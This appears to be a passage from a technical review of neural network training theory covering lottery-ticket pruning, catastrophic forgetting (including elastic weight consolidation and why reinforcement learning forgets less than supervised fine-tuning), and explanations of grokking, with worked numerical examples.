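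Retraining starts from the rewound weights, which are far from the region, so training has to bring them back to it. Paul and colleagues moved the rewound weights in a random direction by the same distance that pruning would have moved them. Whenever the pruning procedure could find a matching network, training from the shifted point also ended in the same region. Early training is therefore robust enough to reach that region despite the disturbance from a new mask.

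The geometry also explains why pruning has to proceed in rounds. Treat the loss around a solution with $D$ remaining weights as a bowl with curvatures $\lambda_i$. If an increase of $\varepsilon$ is acceptable, the region extends a distance $r_i=\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$ in direction $i$. Removing weights moves the network a distance $R$. For a random subspace, the share $f$ of weights that one can remove in a single round and still hit the region is at most about

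$$f_{\max}=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{r_i^2}{R^2+r_i^2}.$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 directions are flat, with $r_i=2$, and the other 100 are steep, with $r_i=0.1$. If removing weights moves the network by $R=1$, each flat direction contributes 0.8 and each steep one almost nothing, so the limit is 72%. At $R=4$, the limit drops to 18%. Removing many weights at once makes $R$ large, so a single drastic cut fails.

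With measured curvatures, the formula predicted fairly well how much random pruning each network could tolerate, and helped explain why this limit fell as the networks became sparser and their loss basins steeper. Removing the smallest weights worked slightly better than the formula predicted, because small weights tended to lie in flatter directions. Pruning by size therefore partly does what Le Cun and colleagues did with second derivatives. Paul and colleagues do not explain why small weights tend to lie in flatter directions.

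Retraining also produces new small weights to remove. Each cut leaves the network with few small weights, and removing larger ones would increase $R$. Training again at the full learning rate produces more new small weights than fine-tuning at a low rate. Choosing the size of each cut to stay inside the region reduced the number of rounds needed to reach the same sparsity on CIFAR-100 from 11 to 7.

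### Signs and early features

The signs of a ticket's starting weights may matter more than their sizes. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found that a ticket with new random weights still trained well if every weight kept its original sign.

In a network with a single hidden unit, a weight that starts with the wrong sign can block training. Let the output be $a\max(wx,0)$ and the target be $x$ for positive inputs, so that training should make $aw=1$. If both weights start at 0.5, they grow to 1. If they start at $a=-1$ and $w=1$, gradient descent with small steps shrinks both towards zero at the same rate. They stay there because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. In a dense network, other units with suitable signs can fit the target instead, but a very sparse network may have no such unit.

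Two papers tried to build on this in 2025. *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) reports that a sparse network can still be trained to reach its old solution if it keeps the signs of its weights and the parameters of its normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Oh, Baik and Lee then trained sparse networks to depend less on the normalisation parameters. Combining the mask and signs with an otherwise untrained network would come closer to a true ticket for larger models, though learning the signs still requires training a network first. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) approaches sparse training from scratch by changing how the weights are parameterised.

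In the small models studied in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), a ticket preserves locations in the network's early feature space that lie close to the codes the trained network will eventually use. Sparse training can rebuild those codes from there. The paper therefore disputes that a ticket is a lucky set of weights. Rules based on feature space identified the useful locations early in training, but weight size became a good guide only once dense training had made the relevant weights large. That delay would explain why the standard procedure needs a trained network to choose its mask, though the evidence comes from toy models.

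### Good subnetworks that need no training

Zhou and colleagues also found masks that make an untrained network useful. They chose only which random weights to keep, trained none of them, and reached 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proved that, for any target network of limited size, a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) showed that the random network needs to be wider than the target only by a logarithmic factor.

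The proof replaces each weight of the target network with a sum of random ones. Suppose the target has a connection with weight 0.70, and the random network has five parallel routes between the same two units, with weights 0.83, −0.41, 0.27, −0.16 and 0.55. Each route passes through an extra hidden unit, and its weight is the product of the random weights into and out of that unit. No single route is close to 0.70, but keeping 0.83, 0.27 and −0.41 and deleting the other two gives 0.69. Five routes have 32 subsets and twenty have about a million, so the error of the best sum shrinks exponentially as routes are added. The number of routes needed per weight therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

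The construction starts from a target whose weights are known. With those weights, one can search the subsets for each connection separately, but the subnetwork is then unnecessary because the target is already available. Without a target, one must search over masks for the whole network, and the number of masks doubles with each additional weight. This search problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

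The theorem also explains little about why Frankle and Carbin's tickets train well, because the subnetworks it describes need no training and its proof doesn't involve gradient descent.

### Pruning at initialisation

Recognising a ticket before training would save a lot of computation, so several groups tried to do it. SNIP, a method from 2019, ranks connections by how sensitive the loss is to removing them from the untrained network. Other methods are designed to preserve the flow of gradients, or to choose a mask without using any data.

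The formula for $\delta E$ suggests one reason why pruning before training is difficult. It identifies weights that can be deleted with little effect on the loss of the network's current function. This is useful once the network has learned a function worth preserving, but before that, training is about to replace the function.

*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods: Random Tickets Can Win the Jackpot* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such methods use any information from the data. Shuffling the surviving connections within each layer did not change the final accuracy. Apparently the methods had found only a suitable number of weights to keep in each layer, and a random mask can keep the same number.

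Frankle and colleagues concluded from rewinding that the best time to prune may be after some training. But they found their own masks by training the network to the end, so they showed that good sparse networks exist early in training, but not how to find them with little computation. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues still listed efficiency and scalability as open problems. Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that progress on finding tickets in advance had been limited, and doubted how much time current hardware could save on networks with scattered zeros.

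Jeffares and van der Schaar also quote Frankle, who said in a 2023 interview that people should stop working on lottery tickets because it was not "the most interesting problem out there". He thought many of the paper's lessons should still inform "how we do science and what science we do". They see the paper's value in ideas that spread to other methods, such as fine-tuning only a small share of a model's weights and storing weights at lower precision while protecting the important ones.

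### What pruning removes first

Pruning can also reveal what a network uses its weights for. Frankle and Carbin's tickets predicted better than the full networks even when both fitted every training example, so some of the removed weights had been making predictions slightly worse. Dziugaite's (2025) lecture *The Dynamics of Memorization in Deep Learning* describes pruning as a form of data-dependent regularisation and reports that leaving some examples underfitted may improve generalisation.

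An experiment that removed training examples instead of weights supports the same conclusion. Dziugaite and her collaborators gave 10% of the examples wrong labels, which the network memorised. The mislabelled examples ranked among the most difficult on a score computed early in training, and leaving them out improved accuracy on new data. Difficult examples with correct labels, such as those from Feldman's rare subpopulations, may still be worth fitting.

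Pruning language models impaired their recall of facts sooner than their ability to learn from context. Dziugaite's group tested recall by asking factual questions, such as who created Wikipedia, without supporting text. To test learning from context, they gave the model a passage containing the answer, sometimes one that contradicted what it had learned in training. They also showed it input-output pairs from a simple function, such as a linear rule or a decision tree, and asked for the next output. Fact recall fell by 5% when about 30% of the weights were removed, while learning from context withstood the removal of 60 to 70%.

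One plausible reason is that each fact takes up part of the model's limited storage, while a single mechanism for using context can serve many questions. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the tasks may also differ in how much damage they tolerate before answers change. Dziugaite suggests sending questions that come with retrieved evidence to a smaller, pruned model, and pruning fully connected layers more heavily than attention layers.

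## Why do networks lose old skills when they learn new ones?

A network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something else, even if it keeps all the weights that pruning would delete. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that showed this. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums in which one of the numbers is 1 until it got them all right, and then on the 17 sums in which one of the numbers is 2. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero after 15.

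People usually forget more slowly than networks do. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded gradually. According to French, researchers had always expected new learning to interfere somewhat with old learning in networks, but had not realised how bad it would be.

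A network that fails on an old task may still hold part of the old solution. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, although later work found that this doesn't always happen.

### Shared weights and lost accuracy

French traces the problem to the single set of weights that a network uses for everything it learns. Sharing weights lets the network generalise, but learning 9 + 2 then changes weights that it needs for 9 + 1.

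This makes interference possible without determining how severe it is. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ be the losses on the two tasks. A small step of gradient descent on the new task changes the old loss by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}} .$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the old loss hardly changes, even when both tasks use every weight. If the network has fully learned the old task, $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$ starts at zero, so the first step barely raises the old loss. The increase grows as the weights move away, and its size depends on how sharply the old loss curves in the directions the new task moves them.

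Lack of capacity is not the main problem either. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to recognise MNIST digits at five different rotations. When it learned all five at once, it reached 91.2% accuracy. When it learned them one after another, it averaged 95.5% on each rotation just after learning it, but 65.9% across all five at the end. So weights that handle all five rotations exist, but training on one rotation at a time did not find them.

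### Elastic weight consolidation

If the damage depends on curvature, one remedy is to hold back the weights to which the old task is most sensitive. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After the old task, they store the trained weights $\tilde\theta$ and then train on the new task with an added penalty:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2,\qquad F_k=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_k}\Big)^{2}\right].$$

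$F_k$ is large if a small change in weight $k$ would strongly alter the network's predictions on old examples. Each weight behaves as if a spring were pulling it back to its old value, and $F_k$ sets the spring's stiffness. $\lambda$ sets how much keeping old skills matters compared with learning new ones.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a closely related penalty. They measure how far the new model's predictions on old inputs have drifted, using the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at the old weights, so its slope there is also zero. The leading term for nearby weights is therefore quadratic, $\frac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information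 matrix. For a network with a million weights this matrix has a trillion entries, so the penalty keeps only the diagonal ones, $F_k$. Le Cun and colleagues had made the same approximation when they estimated which weights to prune.

The pruning example, in which the output depended only on the sum of two weights, showed that this shortcut can underestimate the harm from changing both. It can also overestimate it. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged and does no harm, but both changes still add to the diagonal penalty.

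The quadratic formula also holds only near the old weights, and a new task may require large changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that penalties of this kind work well for a few tasks, but that each weight's importance drifts over many tasks. They think replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training, is perhaps the strongest remedy. EWC has the advantage that it needs no old data once $F_k$ is computed.

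### Training as a series of projections

In the linear regressions used to explain double descent, gradient descent started from zero and found the exact fit with the smallest weights. From any other starting point, it finds the exact fit closest to that point. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to calculate forgetting exactly.

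They assume that each task has infinitely many exact solutions and that some weights $w^*$ solve all the tasks. Training on a task to convergence then projects the current weights onto that task's set of solutions. Writing $e=w-w^*$ for the remaining error in the weights,

$$e_{\text{after}}=P\,e_{\text{before}},$$

where $P$ removes the part of the error that lies along the task's inputs and leaves the rest alone. A projection never makes a vector longer, so the weights never get further from $w^*$. Performance on an old task can get worse all the same.

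Two weights and two tasks are enough to show this. Each task has a single input of length 1, and the angle between the inputs is $t$. After training on the old task, the remaining error has some length $a$ and is perpendicular to the old input, so it doesn't affect the old prediction. Take $a=1$, an old input of $(1,0)$ and an error of $(0,1)$. If the new input is at 45 degrees, $(0.71,0.71)$, training removes the part of the error along it, which is $(0.5,0.5)$. What remains is $(-0.5,0.5)$. The error vector is shorter than before, but it now has a component of $-0.5$ along the old input, so the squared error on the old task is 0.25. For any angle,

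$$\text{loss on the old task}=a^2\sin^2 t\,\cos^2 t=\frac{a^2\sin^2(2t)}{4}.$$

Evron and colleagues average the loss over both tasks, which halves this value. They also calculated what happens when training keeps alternating between the two tasks. With $a=1$, the loss on the old task after each full round of training is:

| Angle between inputs | After training on each task once | After training on each task ten times |
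|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.017 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.03 | practically 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

A network that sees each task once forgets most when the tasks are moderately similar. When the tasks are repeated, forgetting is worst for nearly identical tasks, because each projection onto the other task's solutions removes little of the remaining error.

A long series of small changes can cause much more forgetting than a single large one. The network forgets nothing if the input turns by 90 degrees in one step, but if it turns in nine steps of 10 degrees, with a new task at each step, the loss on the original task ends at 0.76. Each small step barely shortens the error but turns it further towards the original input. Evron and colleagues proved that with enough tasks, in a suitably bad order, the average loss on old tasks can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.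 If the tasks recur in a fixed cycle or in random order, forgetting always shrinks to zero eventually.

Experiments on neural networks roughly agree with the single-pass result. According to Evron and colleagues, Ramasesh and colleagues found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) that overparameterised networks forgot little when tasks were either very similar or very different. In 2021 Sebastian Lee and colleagues trained two-layer "student" networks to imitate one "teacher" network and then another, and found that forgetting was greatest when the teachers were moderately similar. But Lee's team varied the functions to be learned, whereas the linear theory varies the inputs and keeps the true function fixed. The results therefore match the shape of the theory's curve but don't confirm its formula. The theory also doesn't cover contradictory tasks, such as pairing the same syllable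 with a new adjective, where no weights can satisfy both.

### Overlap and what remains to be learned

A wide network that trains lazily, with features that barely change, is linear in its weights, so the linear theory applies to it with the gradient of the output in place of the input. Correcting an error on a new example $x_i$ changes the prediction at an old input $x$ in proportion to the neural tangent kernel $K(x,x_i)$. Thang Doan and colleagues used this in 2021 to relate forgetting to the overlap between tasks in gradient space. If the kernel is zero between every old and every new example, the network forgets nothing.

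They concluded that more closely aligned tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute this conclusion to an upper bound that is too loose. Forgetting depends on both the overlap between the tasks and the errors that the network still makes on the new task. In the two-weight example, the overlap is $\cos t$, the error on the new task before training on it is $a\sin t$, and the square of their product is the loss formula. Forgetting is therefore zero when the tasks are identical, because there is nothing left to learn, and also when they are perpendicular, because they don't overlap, even if there is a lot to learn.

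### Where greater width stops helping

If overlap matters, wide networks ought to forget less, since random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that they do. On the rotated digits, widening the layers from 32 to 2,048 units reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. On 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, making a network eight times wider reduced it from 37.3 to 29.4 points. As expected, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular in wider networks. Making the networks deeper did not help and sometimes made forgetting worse.

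However, Ramasesh and colleagues had found that forgetting hardly depended on width in three kinds of image network. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) found that the benefit of width disappeared when they trained the networks for longer. Mirzadeh and colleagues had trained for only five epochs per task, while Ramasesh and colleagues had trained for 30, long enough to fit the training images perfectly. Wenger and colleagues also found that networks of practical size were not wide enough for the kernel theory to describe them.

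In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) attribute the disagreement to how much the features change. They trained residual networks on a series of tasks made from CIFAR-10, using two kinds of scaling. Forgetting fell as width increased under the scaling that makes very wide networks lazy, but not under μP, which keeps features changing at any width. Longer training also changes the features more, which would explain why it removed the benefit.

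They then varied a number $\gamma_0$ that sets how much the features change, from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). Up to about 0.1, the networks forgot little and wider ones forgot less. Above that, forgetting rose sharply and extra width did not help. Final average accuracy was best at about 0.1 for every width, so one could find this value on a small network and use it for a large one. An infinite-width calculation gave the same pattern, but only for a two-layer network with 30 images, because the computation required grows so quickly with the amount of data.

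This is a success for bottom-up theory. The distinction between lazy and rich training came from studying networks on a single task, and it explained contradictory results about sequences of tasks. However, no single value of $\gamma_0$ was best in every case, and feature learning helped more when the tasks were more similar.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Lazy networks forgot less, but they were worse at learning each task. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (the ability to learn).

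Loss of plasticity is a separate problem, in which a network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new. Suppose a network reaches 90% accuracy on its first task and only 70% on its fiftieth, while a fresh network reaches 90% on the same fiftieth task. The old network has lost plasticity, whether or not it still performs well on the first task. This can happen when a unit that computes $\max(z,0)$ ends up with a negative $z$ for every input. It then always outputs zero and receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it.

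Distinguishing forgetting from a loss of the ability to learn requires measuring accuracy just after each task as well as at the end. The smallest network tested by Mirzadeh and colleagues still averaged 95.5% on each new rotation while its accuracy on old ones fell sharply, so its main problem was forgetting. Replaying old examples addresses forgetting directly but does not guarantee that the network will stay able to learn.

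### Pretraining, scale and fine-tuning

Language models usually learn new tasks after pretraining on a huge range of text, which affects how much they forget. French's review describes how forgetting disappeared in some small networks after they had trained on random samples from a highly regular domain, because later examples then resembled what the networks had already learned. Graldi and colleagues more recently found a similar effect when each task contained many classes of image. The network learned general features from the first task and barely changed them afterwards, and greater width again reduced forgetting. This fits earlier findings that scale reduced forgetting in pretrained models but not in models trained from scratch.

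Larger language models also seem to forget less. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuning moved a model further from its starting point, and that larger models lost less. Huang and colleagues' study of rare tasks suggests a reason. In larger models, updates from ordinary text overlapped less with the direction needed for a rare task.

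Large models also forget. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, even when they were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Mixing in text similar to the pretraining data and adding a mild penalty on the KL divergence from the original model reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, without making the models worse at the new task.

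### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a robot task and, with a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on unrelated tests. RL preserved old abilities much better than SFT at the same accuracy on the new task.

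They then looked for a quantity that predicted forgetting regardless of the method. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over inputs from the new task, $\mathbb E_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$. Computing it requires no old data.

To test this cheaply, they used a small network that had to say whether an MNIST digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Many sets of answers are equally correct. Suppose the original model sees a 4 and gives the probabilities in the middle column here:

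| Answer | Original model | After RL | After SFT with the label "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 74% | 1% |
| 8 | 20% | 25% | 98% |
| Any odd digit | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL from the original model | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

Both fine-tuned models in this invented case are right 99% of the time. RL mostly moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, in proportion to how likely each right answer already was, whereas SFT pulls the model towards whichever right answer the labels happen to contain. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simple linear classifier, that fitting such arbitrary preferences can disturb old predictions even when every label is correct.

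In the digit experiment, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Weight changes, scaled by Fisher information as in EWC, explained 58%, and changes in internal activations explained 52 to 55%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a test that could have refuted the idea. If forgetting depends on KL rather than on RL itself, SFT should cause even less forgetting than RL when its labels keep KL as low as possible. They worked out those labels for the digit task, and SFT on them did cause less forgetting. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model caused about as little forgetting as RL. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like full RL, which suggests that the advantage comes from learning from one's own outputs (on-policy data) rather than from penalising wrong answers.

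Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL finds the perfect solution with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The divergence that best predicted forgetting runs in the opposite direction, so the link between the proof and forgetting rests on experiments. In the digit experiment, the two directions gave similar results, at 93% and 96%. They also say that they cannot explain why a shift on the new task should damage old knowledge.

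The linear theory suggests a partial answer, in which forgetting is the change in the model's predictions on the new task multiplied by the overlap between the tasks. For a fixed model and pair of tasks, the overlap is the same in every run, so the change on the new task alone predicts the forgetting. With different tasks, the same change could cause more or less forgetting.

### Replications and disputes

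Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also attribute this to on-policy data, and removing the usual KL penalty from RL made little difference in most cases. SFT improved substantially when they used the current model to generate new training answers at the start of each epoch. Using answers generated only by the original model was not enough.

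Chen and colleagues also simulated both methods with bell curves, and RL's advantage depended on the starting point. When the model was a single curve that had to stretch or move to cover the new task, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. When it had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, RL moved the second and left the first almost untouched, while SFT drew probability away from the first. They argue that real language models are more like the second case. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, but its version of RL has a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, so retention is partly built in.

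*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) disputes that distance alone explains forgetting. In a small experiment, two fine-tuned models were almost equally far from the original, but one kept 83% of its old performance and the other 95%. The experiment didn't use KL divergence to measure distance, so it doesn't directly refute the rule of Shenfeld and colleagues.

Luo and colleagues tested RL on a harder case, five visual reasoning tasks in a row, chosen to be recent and unfamiliar to the model. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the average accuracies were:

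| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| RL (GRPO) | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| RL (GRPO) with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| RL (GSPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| RL with protected weights | 69.7% | 67.3% |

RL clearly caused forgetting, but SFT caused more, so these results limit the earlier finding without overturning it. Luo and colleagues mistakenly write that Shenfeld and colleagues credited RL's advantage partly to the KL penalty common in RL, when that study used no such penalty. Their objection to the penalty itself is stronger. The penalty limits drift on the new task, but their proof bounds the loss by drift on the old tasks, and the two may differ when the tasks do. In their experiments across three model sizes, the penalty slowed learning without reliably improving final accuracy.

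The last row of the table shows their own method, a descendant of EWC. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises further changes to them. The choice of weights mattered, since marking random weights instead gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%. The form of the penalty also mattered, since penalising squared changes, as EWC does, gave 57.4%. The gain came from penalising absolute changes, which keeps most marked weights close to where they were. The derivation from KL leads to squared changes, so it explains only part of the result.

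RL can cause forgetting even when the task never changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that a question gives no training signal when the model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The questions that drive training therefore change as the model improves, and it can forget how to answer ones it had mastered. To isolate this effect, they collected the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order led to more forgetting in all six settings. For one Llama model learning to program, final accuracy on each question was on average 12.4 percentage points below its best level with the original order, compared with 4.3 points after shuffling.

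Shuffling is impossible during real RL because later answers don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead replayed earlier successful answers alongside new ones. This reduced forgetting, and final accuracy stayed the same or rose.

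## What was learned from late generalisation (grokking) and from training at the edge of stability?

In grokking, a network trained for far longer than seems useful begins to do well on new examples, often suddenly, long after it has fitted its training set. Researchers first saw this on artificial tasks with no practical use, whereas they found the edge of stability, where sharpness hovers around $2/\eta$, in the training of standard networks. Theorists began from the observation in both cases, so comparing them shows how top-down theory fares when it starts from an unusual case and when it starts from a common one.

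### Learning a division table

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on arithmetic tables, including one for division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so $90+10=3$. Dividing $a$ by $b$ means finding the number that gives $a$ when multiplied by $b$. They trained the network on a random half of the division table's 9,312 entries. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

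The network reached nearly perfect training accuracy in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half of the table hardly improved for 100,000 steps, and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. An engineer who trained for 50 times as long as the network needed to fit the training data would still have concluded that it couldn't generalise.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For another table, which combines ways of reordering five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the entries, each percentage point removed increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. Weight decay helped more than any other change to training, and with it the network needed less than half as many examples as with most of the others. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which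 was later a problem for theories that rely on it.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned by the end of such a run. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and strong weight decay. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

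The network turns addition into rotation. A smaller modulus shows how this works. Modulo 7, give each number $a$ the angle $a\times 360°/7$, so that the seven numbers sit evenly around a circle. To add 5 and 4, the network looks up the cosine and sine of their angles, 257° and 206°, and combines them with a school identity:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta=(-0.22)(-0.90)-(-0.97)(-0.43)=-0.22 .$$

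A similar identity gives the sine, 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 103°, the angle of the number 2, and $5+4=9$ is indeed 2 modulo 7. Finally, the network scores each candidate $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and the sum:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

On a single circle of 113 numbers, two wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore used five circles, on which consecutive numbers were 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while an answer too high by one scores about −2.

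Nanda and colleagues checked this description by removing parts of the output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

They then measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training sums. From then until epoch 9,400, the rotation algorithm steadily took over on the training data, but test loss stayed high because the memorised answers still interfered. Test loss fell only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised, so the sudden improvement was the last stage of a gradual change.

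This is a very complete account of what one network learned, but Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the improvement would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. The algorithm also doesn't explain why the network memorised first.

### Three explanations for the delay

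The networks in these experiments give each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits $z_k$ into probabilities, $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between two circuits inside the network, one that stores the training answers and one that computes them with an algorithm. Both can fit the training data, but weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights to produce the same logits. Storage needs larger weights for each additional example, while the algorithm needs the same weights for any number. Suppose storage adds one unit of weight decay penalty per 50 examples and the algorithm adds 40 units in total. The two penalties are equal at 2,000 examples. With more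 data than that, training can reduce the total loss by replacing storage with the algorithm, but this happens late because the algorithm forms more slowly.

If this is right, taking data away should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the full addition table until it was perfect, then continued training on a small part of the table. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero, which they called ungrokking. It resembles catastrophic forgetting, except that the network saw no new examples. As they had predicted, the critical size was the same for different strengths of weight decay, because changing the strength changes the penalty on both circuits equally.

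They also suspected that networks near the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and reach only middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did. This is weaker support, because either outcome would have fit the theory.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute late generalisation to late feature learning. A network that starts in the lazy regime first fits the training data with its initial features, which may suit the task badly, and learns better ones later. They studied a network learning the square of one unknown combination of $D$ inputs. Its hidden units compute $h+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$, and its initial kernel has eigenvalues of $1/D$ for linear functions and $2\epsilon/D^2$ for quadratic ones. With $D=100$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, these are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the lazy network learns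 linear functions 100 times faster, even though the target has no linear part. Test loss rises while the network learns these linear functions, and falls once its weights line up with the unknown combination.

The theory predicts that multiplying the network's output by a smaller number should remove the delay, because it makes training richer. It did so for handwritten digits and for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had previously made networks grok on images by starting them with unusually large weights. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay without changing the size of those weights, so large weights seem to matter because they make training lazy.

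Second, the delay should depend on how well the initial kernel fits the labels. Kumar and colleagues used the kernel's own eigenvectors as labels. With the eigenvector that has the largest eigenvalue, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalised from the data it had.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training continues after a network gets every training answer right. Cross-entropy can still fall if all the logits grow. For a choice between two answers with logits of 2 and 0, the loss is 0.127, and doubling both logits reduces it to 0.018 without changing the prediction. Scaling up the weights has this effect in many networks. After the networks had fitted their data, the updates to the output layers pointed mostly along the existing weights,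 with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9, so training was making the networks more confident instead of changing what they computed.

Eventually this runs into the limits of computer arithmetic. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds the 112 others by 30. After dividing by the largest term, the softmax denominator is $1 + 112\,e^{-30} \approx 1 + 10^{-11}$, which the computer rounds to 1. The loss is then exactly zero, and the right answer no longer produces a gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their runs, generalisation stopped when the collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit numbers and earlier with 16-bit ones.

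They tested the explanation with two changes to training. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly prevented the collapse. Networks then grokked without any regularisation, in settings where they otherwise never generalised. The second change removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along the weights:

$$g_\perp=g-\frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta .$$

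With weights $(2,0)$ and gradient $(-5,1)$, only $(0,1)$ remains. This removed the delay itself, and one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

| Explanation | Cause of the delay | Strongest test it passed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing circuits | The circuit that needs smaller weights forms more slowly | Taking data away reversed grokking at a size that did not depend on weight decay | Grokking without weight decay |
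| Lazy to rich | The network fits the data before it learns useful features | Changing the output scale alone removed the delay | How long the delay lasts |
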